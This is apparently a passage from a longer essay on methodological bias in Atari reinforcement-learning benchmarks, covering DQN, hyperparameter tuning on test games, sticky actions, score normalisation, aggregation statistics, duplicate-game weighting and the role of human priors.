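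An agent can also read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) notes that this memory is small enough for a planner to search efficiently and cites earlier work that did so. Reading memory didn't similarly help Bellemare and colleagues' learning methods. Although their memory-based method received the state of the game directly and BASS worked from pixels, the memory-based method was significantly better than BASS on 20 games and significantly worse on 29.

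### The Deep Q-Network

DeepMind's first DQN paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), changed how most researchers used the benchmark. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a neural network to play from the screen, without the hand-made descriptions of colours and objects that earlier methods needed.

DQN shrinks each screen, turns it grey and crops it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels that roughly covers the playing area. The network takes the last four of these images, so that it can detect movement, and estimates for each action how many points will eventually follow, with later points counting for less. To improve the estimates, DQN compares each one with the reward it actually got plus its own best estimate for the next situation:

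target = reward + γ × (highest estimate among the next actions)

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. If γ is 0.9, the reward is 1 and the best next estimate is 5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network estimated 5.0, training adjusts its weights to move the estimate toward 5.5. The program stores up to a million recent experiences and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are so alike that learning from them in order can fail badly.

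DQN used the same network design and learning algorithm for seven games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. After training for 10 million frames on each game, it had a higher average score than an expert human in Pong (20 against −3), Breakout (168 against 31) and Enduro (470 against 368). It scored far below the human in Q\*bert (1,952 against 18,900) and Seaquest (1,705 against 28,010), where a player has to plan further ahead.

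This approach was more general than the earlier learning methods, which had relied on knowledge of how Atari games use colour. But no games were held back for testing. Three of the seven games came from Bellemare and colleagues' tuning set and the other four from their test set, and Mnih and colleagues reported results on every game they tried.

The researchers also changed one setting for Space Invaders. DQN normally chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. The game's lasers blink in step with that rhythm, so they never appeared in the frames the agent received, and the researchers had it choose on every third frame instead. They disclosed the change, and it was reasonable, but they had to look at the game to know it was needed. Machado and colleagues attribute the blinking to 1970s televisions, whose screens faded slowly enough that a game could draw an object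 on alternate frames without viewers noticing. DeepMind later had DQN combine neighbouring frames, which handles blinking in every game without a special setting for any of them.

Other decisions applied to all seven games and could still have favoured DQN. In training, the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that one learning speed would work for games with very different scores. The agent then can't tell small rewards from large ones, which Mnih and colleagues acknowledged might hurt its performance in some games. They also gave the network one output per valid action, which meant between 4 and 18 outputs depending on the game. The environment can supply the list of valid actions, but Bellemare and colleagues chose not to use it. The published comparison between DQN and their methods therefore partly reflects the different action lists,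 and Mnih and colleagues didn't measure how much the shorter one helped.

### Tuning on the games in the results table

DeepMind published an expanded version of DQN in 2015. Machado and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm to reach human-level control on a large fraction of the games, and many researchers copied its training and testing procedure. Each agent practised for 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play. DeepMind tested the agent at intervals during training and reported scores for the best version.

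Reporting an agent's best version hides any later loss of skill. In Centipede, one of Machado and colleagues' agents reached a high score early on, but its score then dropped sharply. A method like that does well when researchers report the peak but poorly when they report the last 100 episodes, as Machado and colleagues recommend. The original DQN results also came from one run per game. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulation of 10,000 papers that each used only a few runs while tuning. Such papers can rank the algorithms in the wrong order.

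Bellemare and colleagues had measured practice in episodes. Good players survive longer, so the agents that learned fastest also got the most practice. Counting frames, as DeepMind did, removes that advantage, but researchers still choose the total, which can affect which agent comes out ahead. Machado and colleagues compared DQN on 60 games with Blob-PROST, a simple agent that Liang and colleagues built to record distances between coloured objects. DQN was ahead on fewer than a fifth of the games after 10 million frames, but the two were about level after 100 million.

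By 2017, researchers were using the five-game tuning set inconsistently. According to Machado and colleagues, some tuned their settings on the whole suite of games, in some cases separately for each game. The suite then measures how well a method can do after its designers have adjusted it to these particular games. Machado and colleagues asked researchers to return to separate sets for tuning and testing, and pointed out that with only 60 standard games, a method could overfit to all of them.

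*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which introduced an improved DQN, argues that this is not a serious danger because the games look and play so differently that one fixed group of settings can't do well on all of them unless the learning algorithm itself is good. This is a fair point about large differences between algorithms, since no choice of learning speed would have made DISCO perform as well as DQN.

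Atari results are much less convincing for comparing good algorithms with similar scores. Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, did well after 200 million frames. Researchers then began testing agents after only 100,000 interactions, or about two hours of play, in a benchmark called Atari 100k. A newer method, SiMPLe, was an early contender there until other researchers carefully retuned Rainbow for the shorter test and beat it. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the winner, Data-Efficient Rainbow, was the same algorithm as Rainbow with different settings. Arguably, the original settings were too closely tuned to the long test, and the new ones to the short test. Tuning can't make a poor algorithm good at dozens of games, but it can determine which of two good ones a paper calls the best.

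Researchers also choose which Atari games to use. *Don't flatten, tokenize!* (2024), a paper about a new network design, tested most of its ideas on 20 games from an earlier paper so that the results would be comparable. It also used the 26 games of Atari 100k and repeated some of the main experiments on 60 games. The lists of 20 and 26 share 17 games. Neither includes Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! or Tennis, in which an agent that explores at random almost never finds points or mostly loses them, so a method whose strength is exploration would have little advantage on either list. Reusing a list keeps researchers from picking games that favor their own method, but it also preserves any bias in the original selection.

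### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues added randomness, which they call sticky actions, to defeat the memorising Brute. At each frame, there is a 25% chance that the previous action continues instead of the new one. An agent that keeps requesting a new move usually gets it at once, and has a 1 in 64 chance of still waiting after three frames. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames on the five original tuning games, first with exact controls and then with sticky actions.

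| Game | Brute | Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With exact controls, the Brute came first on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions it came last on all five games.

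Sticky actions didn't affect the two ordinary learners equally, though. Blob-PROST lost 18% of its score on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders, while DQN lost 11% on Asterix and nothing on Space Invaders. As a result, DQN overtook Blob-PROST on Space Invaders, where Blob-PROST had led with exact controls. Across 60 games, Machado and colleagues found that the new rule didn't seem to favour either algorithm, since each did better on the same number of games. Their scores were lower than previously published results only on Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

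Researchers had already tried other ways of adding randomness. One was to begin each episode with a random number of frames in which the agent does nothing, but this has no effect in Freeway, and a Brute-like program can still exploit a game that is deterministic from then on. Another was to start from random points in recorded human games, but the game is still deterministic after that, and someone has to pick the starting points. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones adds noise throughout an episode, but in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong hop off the edge loses a life. With sticky actions, an agent can guard against this by letting go of the joystick before it reaches the edge.

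Machado and colleagues describe their method as "free from researcher bias". It is less open to bias than hand-picked starting points, but researchers still decided to make the controls unreliable and chose the 25% rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sticky actions, starting conditions, evaluation length and reporting practices as issues that later work on the benchmark raised, and concludes that success on a benchmark doesn't depend only on the algorithm.

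### Superhuman scores and simpler games

DQN beat a human expert on three of seven Atari games in 2013, and by 2020 learning agents had reached superhuman scores on all the games in the benchmark, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The 2020 result covered 57 games and used a controller that adjusted how the agent learned each one. Superhuman scores on familiar Atari games after long practice are therefore no longer new. They don't mean that one trained program can play every game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that DQN used the same architecture and training procedure for each game, but a network trained on one couldn't play another well.

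Researchers have kept using the games for other questions. *OCAtari* (2023) introduced a version of the benchmark that gives agents a list of the objects on the screen. It also found that the Arcade Learning Environment was by far the most used reinforcement learning benchmark on the website Papers with Code, and that publications using it were increasing. *CALE* (2024) lets agents use continuous actions instead of the 18 fixed ones, so that algorithms designed for controlling robots can play too. In 2026, Korkmaz used the games to study how rankings change with the amount of practice, and Omi and colleagues' comparison of algorithms that learn from recorded attempts includes 52 Atari environments.

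Blüml and colleagues used modified Atari games to test whether superhuman agents understand the games they play. Researchers usually test an agent's robustness by making its task harder, but people also do worse when a game gets harder, so a lower score is difficult to interpret. Blüml and colleagues instead built HackAtari, a set of variations on the Arcade Learning Environment, and ran agents on simplified versions of the games they had trained on, without letting the agents adapt first. A player who understands a game should do at least about as well when it gets simpler.

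The researchers tested agents on 17 games and people on 15. They recruited 160 people and analysed the results of 128, although one passage of the paper gives 134. Unlike the people, the agents systematically suffered what Blüml and colleagues call "huge performance drops". These drops occurred with several algorithms and network architectures, not only with DQN.

Blüml and colleagues attribute the drops to shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to go with success in the original game. Suppose the opponent's paddle in Pong always follows the ball. An agent could learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball and still win every match. If the opponent then stood still for part of the rally, the game would be easier for a person, but the agent would lose its cue. According to *OCAtari*, agents can learn misaligned policies of this kind even in Pong, and tools that try to explain an agent's behaviour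 afterwards don't detect them.

This is ordinary overfitting rather than method overfitting, since each trained network is fitted too closely to one version of one game. Holding back 50 games wouldn't reveal it, because the agent still trains on each test game before being scored on it. The study is strong evidence that a high Atari score overstates how well an agent would handle a slightly different game. It is weaker evidence of method bias, since a drop in every algorithm's score needn't change their ranking. People also have a lifetime of experience with moving objects, which the agents lacked.

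The simplified games aren't independently made either, because AI researchers decided what to simplify. An alternative is to use the variations that Atari's own designers made. Many cartridges came with several game modes and difficulty levels, which players selected with switches on the console, and the version of the environment that Machado and colleagues released in 2017 lets researchers select the single-player options. A different mode of Freeway, for example, can change the traffic without a researcher designing the change. An evaluator could train an agent on one mode and test it on another, although someone would still have to choose the training mode.

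## Does averaging over many games cancel the remaining bias?

Any single commercial game may happen to suit one kind of method. Researchers who test on such games expect these accidental advantages to cancel out when they average over many games. Averaging removes advantages that vary at random from game to game, but not an advantage that one method has across the whole set.

In 2011, Schaul and colleagues gave the statistical case for using many games. They proposed that an evaluator draw games at random and average an agent's results. The average becomes more accurate as the evaluator adds games. They advise anyone who can run only a handful to give every agent the same ones, to counteract the effects of the particular selection. This corrects for a hard game, which lowers every agent's score, but not for a game that suits one agent better than another. They also thought it harmless if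 most of the drawn games were trivial or impossible, because all reasonable agents would solve the trivial ones and all would fail the impossible ones, leaving the remaining games to determine the ranking.

### An advantage that every game shares

Suppose two methods, A and B, would do equally well across the whole range of tasks that a benchmark stands for. On each game, let d be A's score minus B's score. It has two parts:

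d = b + e

Here b is A's advantage throughout the pool of games, and e is whatever else helps A or B on that game. e averages zero over the whole pool. In a fair pool, b would be zero too.

Averaging d over n games gives b plus the average of e. Games that happen to help A offset games that happen to help B, so the average of e shrinks towards zero as n grows. Its typical size, the standard error, is the spread of e divided by the square root of n. But b is the same in every game, so averaging does not reduce it.

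Suppose b is 5 points and e has a spread (standard deviation) of 20 points. If e follows a bell curve, the results look like this:

| Games | Standard error | Chance that A comes out ahead | Range of A's measured lead, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 | 71% | −12.5 to 22.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 96% | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| 500 | 0.9 | almost 100% | 3.2 to 6.8 |

When A and B are equally good, a careful researcher with five games would usually conclude, correctly, that the test can't separate them, but with 500 games would report a clear win for A. If B were 3 points better, A would still come out 2 points ahead on average and would win about 99% of 500-game comparisons.

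The cancellation argument holds if the advantages centre on zero in the pool that the games come from and are roughly independent of one another. A random draw, such as the one Bellemare and colleagues used to pick their 50 test games, makes the sample resemble the pool, but it doesn't make the pool fair. The game makers' independence from AI labs doesn't guarantee a fair pool either. Across many unrelated pools, the shared advantage b might favour A as often as B, but a benchmark built from one pool has only one value of b, so averaging over its games can't cancel it.

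A researcher also cannot find b by studying the benchmark's results. If A leads by five points on every game, the scores look the same whether A is the better method or the games suit it. The researcher needs to test the methods on tasks from outside the pool to tell which is true.

### Fifty games that count as fewer than five

Correlation is another way to express the same problem. The bias b is uncertain until someone chooses a pool of games, since one console's games might favour A and another's might favour B. Suppose b varies from pool to pool with a standard deviation of 10 points, and e still has a standard deviation of 20. Their variances are 100 and 400, so the total variance for one game is 500. Two games from the same pool share b but not e, so the correlation r between their advantages is 100/500, or 0.2.

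The variance of an average over n of these games is 500 × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If the games were unrelated, it would be 500/n. Correlated games are therefore worth fewer unrelated ones:

effective number of games = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0.2, 50 games count as 50/10.8, or about 4.6, unrelated games. Five hundred games count as just under 5, and no number of games from that pool can count as more than 1/r, or 5. The standard error for 50 games is therefore 10.4 points, instead of the 2.8 that a researcher would calculate by treating them as unrelated. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and a weaker correlation has a much smaller effect. With r at 0.02, 50 games count as about 25.

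Drawing games from several pools reduces the standard error more than adding games from the same pool. Ten games from each of five pools, with unrelated values of b, would have a standard error of about 5.3 points, half that of 50 games from one pool. Bellemare and colleagues suggested moving on to Commodore 64 games and then Nintendo games once agents could play Atari games in general. They wanted harder games, but mixing consoles in one benchmark would also reduce the risk from a shared advantage, if the consoles' games didn't all favour the same method.

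### Making scores comparable

Before averaging, researchers have to put the games' scores on a common scale, since a hundred points may be a triumph in one game and a failure in another. Bellemare and colleagues take a low and a high reference score for each game and calculate

normalised score = (score − low) / (high − low)

Researchers disagree about which reference scores to use.

*Random normalisation* divides an agent's score by the absolute value of the score that random button presses earn. In Freeway a random agent scores almost nothing, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 become thousands. In Asteroids random play does so well that no learning agent in the study had a normalised score above 1. Normalised scores would also change if a game's designers had added a fixed bonus to every score, even though the bonus has nothing to do with skill.

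*Baseline normalisation* takes the range from the scores of a set of simple agents. Bellemare and colleagues used 37 of them. One pressed buttons at random, 18 each repeated a single action, and another 18 did so 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. The worst score among the 37 counts as 0 and the best as 1.

*Human normalisation*, the usual choice for Atari today, sets random play to 0 and a chosen human's score to 100%. *Inter-algorithm normalisation* uses only the methods being compared, so the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1.

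The table shows the last three applied to the average scores of the five learning methods in Zaxxon, a shooting game. Besides BASS and DISCO, the methods were Basic, which records the colours in each part of the screen; LSH, which converts whole screens into short codes so that similar screens tend to get similar codes; and RAM, which reads the console's memory.

| Method | Raw score | Baseline-normalised | Human-normalised | Inter-algorithm |
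|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSH | 3,365 | about 1,680 | 410% | 1.00 |
| BASS | 2,069 | about 1,030 | 252% | 0.61 |
| Basic | 1,392 | about 700 | 170% | 0.40 |
| RAM | 304 | about 150 | 37% | 0.07 |
| DISCO | 70 | about 35 | 9% | 0.00 |

Baseline-normalised scores in Zaxxon are very large because the best simple agent averaged only 2 points. In Freeway, where a simple agent reached 22.5 points, the best learning method has a normalised score of 0.85. Normalising by the random agent's score is impossible in Zaxxon because that agent averaged 0.0.

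Human-normalised scores depend on which player is used as the baseline. The player in Bellemare and colleagues' study was a beginner who had never played Atari 2600 games and averaged 156 points in Seaquest. Against that baseline, BASS's 665 points give a human-normalised score of about 1,160%. The expert who played Seaquest for DeepMind's first DQN paper scored 28,010, which would put BASS at about 2%. Bellemare and colleagues add that people often play without trying to maximise their score, and that they have knowledge a general-purpose agent lacks.

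Inter-algorithm scores can't exceed 1, so no single game can dominate the average, but a tiny difference in points can count as much as a huge one. In Montezuma's Revenge, Basic averaged 10.7 points and no other method averaged more than 0.3. Basic's inter-algorithm score is therefore 1.00 and the others' are at most 0.03, although all five methods essentially failed. Adding a sixth method could also change the gaps between the first five methods' scores.

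### Mean, median or middle half

Even when scores are on one scale, the ranking can depend on how they are combined. LSH led on the mean baseline-normalised score because of one game, Zaxxon. Averaged over 55 games, that result alone puts LSH almost 12 points ahead of BASS. The lead disappears on the median, which is the score of the middle game when the games are ordered by score.

Bellemare and colleagues also compared each pair of methods game by game, counting only statistically significant differences. LSH, which ranked first on the mean, came fourth of five in these comparisons. It lost to BASS by 36 games to 17, to Basic by 34 to 18, and to RAM by 36 to 15, and beat only DISCO.

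The median also has weaknesses. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. Suppose an agent has one run on each of eight games, with normalised scores of 0, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 3 and 40. Its mean is 5.8, its median 0.9 and its interquartile mean 0.85. If the 0.4 drops to 0, the median stays at 0.9 but the interquartile mean falls to 0.75.

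The interquartile mean has become common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the 2025 study of simplified Atari games, uses it because a few runs with unusually high scores can make the mean overstate typical performance. But it also discards the bottom quarter of scores, which tends to include games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where most agents score close to nothing. An algorithm could therefore make modest progress on those games without raising its interquartile mean.

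Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed algorithms trained for 200 million frames on 55 Atari games, and found that ranking them by median gave a different order than ranking them by interquartile mean. The algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score, but Rainbow had more runs above lower thresholds. Which is better depends on whether the reader cares more about very high scores or decent scores on many games. They therefore recommend showing the whole distribution of scores, and say that finding the best single summary is still an open question.

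Researchers could therefore bias a comparison by trying several summaries and reporting the one that favours their method. But no summary removes an advantage that a method has on every game. If A scores five points more than B on every game, A leads by five points on the mean, median, interquartile mean, and any weighted average whose weights add up to 100%.

### What the error bars leave out

Training is partly random, so the same algorithm can get quite different scores on the same game in different runs. This is a third source of error, after the shared advantage and the game-specific ones. Agarwal and colleagues measured it by running five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k, the short-practice benchmark, then drawing smaller sets of those runs to see how much a paper's reported median depends on luck.

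Papers typically used 3 to 10 runs. Many researchers believed that 20 or 30 would be enough, but Agarwal and colleagues estimated that closer to 50 to 100 are needed if the summary is the median. Even with 100 runs on each side, they could get a 20% difference when comparing an algorithm with itself. Their results suggest that Data-Efficient Rainbow, the retuned version of Rainbow, may be better than a rival called OTR, although OTR had the higher published medians. Detecting the same improvement takes far fewer runs with the interquartile mean.

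Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a single score, calculated with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the researchers started with. It then calculates the overall score and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) follows this procedure with 50,000 repetitions but only three runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues had warned that intervals from three runs are too narrow, and found that the method works well from about ten runs.

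The procedure redraws the runs but keeps the games fixed, so the interval shows how much the result might change if someone trained the same algorithms again on the same games, not how much it might change on other games. A researcher could redraw the games too, and the wider interval would also reflect chance in which games were chosen. It still wouldn't reflect b, because every game in the pool has it.

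Run-to-run noise is also no reason to use fewer games. Suppose a researcher can run each algorithm 150 times, and that the game-specific advantages and the noise in a single comparison each have a standard deviation of 20 points. Three runs on each of 50 games give a standard error of about 3.3 points. Thirty runs on each of five games give 9.1, because extra runs on the same games don't average out the game-specific advantages. Averaging over many games reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't remove an advantage that an algorithm has across all the games.

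### How many different tests do 57 games contain?

Cost is the main reason researchers use fewer games. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, estimate that a single run of Rainbow on all 57 standard games would take 13,680 hours on a graphics processor and cost between about $10,700 and $35,800. They looked for a small set of games whose results nearly match those of the full set.

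They collected published results for 62 algorithms tested on at least 40 of the games. They took logarithms of the scores because even human-normalised scores differed by many orders of magnitude. They then tried every possible set of five eligible games, fitted a formula that predicts an algorithm's median over all 57 games from its scores on the five, and kept the set with the smallest error. The chosen games were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Predictions from these five are typically within about 10% of the true median.

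One well-chosen game predicts overall performance surprisingly well. Name This Game alone predicts the median with an error of about 27%, compared with about 39% for the seven games in the first DQN paper. Zaxxon, which had distorted the mean in 2012, was the best single predictor once researchers measured it on a suitable scale, so the distortion came from the normalisation rather than the game.

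The five games explain 71.5% of the variation in log scores across all 57 games, and a set of ten explains 80%. The two most closely correlated games are Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have very similar rules and differ mainly in their graphics, so testing on both adds little. Skiing has a correlation of about −0.5 with Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and River Raid. It awards all its points at the end of the run, and agents easily learn to race to the finish and ignore the penalties for missed flags.

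In the formula for the effective number of games, r measures whether two games give the same method an undeserved advantage. These figures don't give r because Aitchison and colleagues measured whether algorithms that score well on one game also score well on another, and much of that agreement may come from some algorithms being better than others. The correlations still show that 57 games contain far fewer than 57 separate tests of ability.

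With 62 algorithms and almost four million possible sets of five games, some sets will fit well by luck. Aitchison and colleagues tested their chosen set on four algorithms from a later paper that was not in their data. The predicted medians were 13% to 26% too low, with an average error of 19%. Relative to the best algorithm, the average error was about 7%, and only two algorithms swapped places in the ranking. This is decent evidence that the five games work as a substitute for the full set that takes less compute.

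Aitchison and colleagues chose the five games to reproduce the 57-game median, so agreement between the two sets isn't evidence that either is fair, and any advantage built into the median carries over. They checked for bias and found no significant difference in accuracy between low-, medium- and high-scoring algorithms, but they didn't compare different kinds of method. The five games also predict performance poorly on games that reward exploration, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing on those separately.

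### Giving duplicates less weight

Near-duplicate games waste computing time and can also change which method wins. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this by comparing three agents on three tasks, then adding a fourth task that is a minor variant of the third.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Average of first three | Average of all four |
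|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Agent A wins on the first three tasks and comes last on all four, although the extra task measures almost nothing new.

Their remedy, Nash averaging, sets the weights through an imaginary contest between two players. One picks a mixture of agents to get a high score, and the other picks a mixture of tasks to keep the score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. Several equilibria may exist, so Balduzzi and colleagues take the one that spreads its weight most evenly and use its task weights in the average. If someone adds an exact copy of a task, the two copies share the original's weight and the ranking stays the same, so researchers could include every task they have without worrying about duplicates.

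Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published Atari results for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 games. Five games received all the weight: Double Dunk (32%), Centipede (29%), Private Eye (about 22%), Asterix (13%) and Montezuma's Revenge (5%). Several agents were ahead of the human under the ordinary average, but the human tied for first with the best agents under Nash averaging. They concluded that agents seemed to have surpassed people only because the benchmark had too many games that suited the agents and too few that tested specifically human skills.

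That conclusion depends heavily on the method. The player who picks the tasks is an opponent, so the games that are hardest for the strongest agents get the weight. The result is closer to a worst case than to a typical one, and Balduzzi and colleagues call the method "a harsh master". The weights also depend on which agents are compared, and a small change in the scores can shift them abruptly. The scores still need normalising first, which Balduzzi and colleagues did by rescaling each game using the lowest and highest scores in the table. The tie they found is also out of date, since agents had passed the human reference scores on all 57 games by 2020.

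*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which borrows from voting theory, raises a broader objection to methods that ignore duplicates. Such a method can end up judging agents on just a few tasks even when plenty of data exist, and it leaves evaluators no way to give important tasks more weight. For example, a developer might include five driving tests in a benchmark because driving matters five times as much as parking, but the method could treat four of them as redundant.

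Other researchers still find immunity to duplicates attractive. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) traces Nash averaging back to maximal lotteries, an older idea from voting theory, and proposes a more general rating with the same immunity. It notes that duplication now matters for language models too, since people test them on huge collections of prompts that measure overlapping skills. Removing duplicates would keep repeated games from counting extra. But if every game gives A the same five points, reweighting the games still gives A five points.

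### Games on which weaker methods do better

Researchers can also look for individual games that disagree with the rest. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, do this with item response theory, which educational testers use to analyse exam questions. The method estimates an ability θ for each AI system, and a difficulty h and a discrimination a for each game. The chance that a system succeeds at a game is

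1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − h)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If a is large, systems slightly above that level almost always succeed and those slightly below it almost always fail. If a is near zero, success has little to do with ability. If a is negative, stronger systems succeed less often than weaker ones.

They gathered Atari results for about 40 learning methods and counted a score at or above the human level as a success. They dropped the games on which every method succeeded or every method failed, which left 41. Venture, Centipede, Video Pinball and Tennis had negative discrimination, and the other 37 had positive discrimination. They suggest that Tennis is one of the four because agents can refuse to serve. They ran the same analysis on 23 programs from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, which tests programs on small two-dimensional games that the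 programs' makers haven't seen. In that analysis, 6 of 154 game levels had negative discrimination.

About 90% of the Atari games that separate the methods at all rank them in roughly the same direction. A single odd game can't do much harm in an average of 41. Ranking the methods by estimated ability gave almost the same result as ranking them by ordinary averages.

The analysis can't rule out an advantage shared across games, because it has no outside measure of ability. It rates a system's ability by its success on the games in the set, adjusted for their difficulty. If most of the games favoured neural networks that scan the screen with small filters, those networks would be rated highly able by definition. A game that didn't favour them, and on which other methods won, would then look faulty.

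Two sensible analyses disagree widely about Centipede. Its negative discrimination under item response theory would be a reason to treat it with caution or drop it, but Nash averaging gives it 29% of the total weight. The two studies used different collections of agents, which may explain part of the gap. The methods also differ, since item response theory favours games whose results agree with those of most other games, while Nash averaging favours games that are hard for the strongest agents.

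Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo don't recommend automatically deleting games with negative discrimination. Some may have faulty scoring or depend too much on chance, and a benchmark is better without those. Others may test a skill that the other games in the set don't, and the two researchers suggest adding more games of that kind. They also warn against adding many small variations of one problem, because systems could then specialise in that group. To decide which explanation applies to Tennis or Centipede, someone has to play the game and look at how it awards points.

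## What biases do games made for people bring with them?

Designers of commercial games expected players to know already that keys open doors, that people climb ladders and that a skull means danger. An AI system with this knowledge has less to learn than one that starts from nothing. This could give it an advantage on nearly every game made for people, and averaging scores across those games wouldn't remove it.

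### The same game with the clues hidden

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps human players. They call what a player believes before the game begins a prior. They built a small browser platform game with exploration problems like those in Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes, a pink enemy and falls. The researchers told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but not what the goal was or what earned a reward.

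The researchers then redrew the game in several ways, keeping the shortest route to the door the same. For each version they recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Nobody played more than one version.

| Version | What players could no longer rely on | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing hidden | 1.8 | 3.3 |
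| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | knowing how to use a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | knowing what things are | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | seeing where they could walk and climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures swapped, so that enemies look like coins | trusting what things look like | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and a different texture for every platform and ladder | expecting similar things to behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
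| Platforms covered in blocks, most of them decoys | seeing where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues hidden at once | any of the above except how to use a ladder | about 20 | 40 |

Two other versions changed the physics or the controls instead of the pictures. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

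Players who couldn't tell what the objects were had trouble guessing the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 players did when the objects were shown as plain blocks. Misleading pictures slowed players down more than blank ones. The largest single effects came from hiding two very general clues, that anything that stands out is worth a visit and that things that look alike behave alike.

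With all the visual clues hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the 20-minute average covers only those who finished, it understates the difficulty. These results come from one short game that AI researchers made, so the exact ratios may not hold for commercial games.

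### Which methods gain from familiar pictures

Human knowledge affects any comparison between people and machines. In a simpler pair of games, Dubey and colleagues found that people needed about 3,000 actions to finish the original and 6,500 to finish a redrawn version. A reinforcement learning agent that earned extra reward for curiosity needed about 4 million for each. The agent therefore needed roughly 1,300 times as many actions as people on the original and 600 times as many on the redrawn version, although its performance hardly changed.

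The agent had some assumptions too. Dubey and colleagues tested it on small versions of the masked games, and hiding the objects, their meaning or the walkable areas made no significant difference. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole screen and so tends to treat things that look alike the same way. The figures are averages over five successful runs, so they don't show whether masking made the agent fail more often.

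The same effect can give one AI method an advantage over another. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which learns from both images and text, to rate short clips of an agent's past attempts. The agent then trained on the highly rated clips more often. Across game-playing and robotics tasks, agents trained this way had average success rates 15–57% higher than agents trained with earlier methods.

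To find the source of the gain, they altered the pictures the rating model saw but not what the agent saw. Learning slowed when they swapped the objects' pictures so that traps looked like goals. When they replaced the objects with random noise patterns, the agent did no better than one using a standard method that replays the experiences the agent predicted worst. The advantage depended on the rating model recognising things such as keys and doors. This method would therefore come out ahead on a benchmark of recognisable games but might only tie on one of abstract games.

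An agent can also have human-like assumptions built in by hand. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built one called EMPA. It assumes that a game consists of objects, some of which pursue goals, and that things happen when objects touch. It works out the likely rules, deliberately tries contacts it hasn't seen yet, and plans by simulating what would follow. Tsividis and colleagues compared it with 300 people on 90 small Atari-style games. They measured learning efficiency as

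(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, starts with none of these assumptions. It was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. When the researchers replaced EMPA's directed exploration with occasional random moves, it failed badly on games that require a long sequence of steps before anything good happens.

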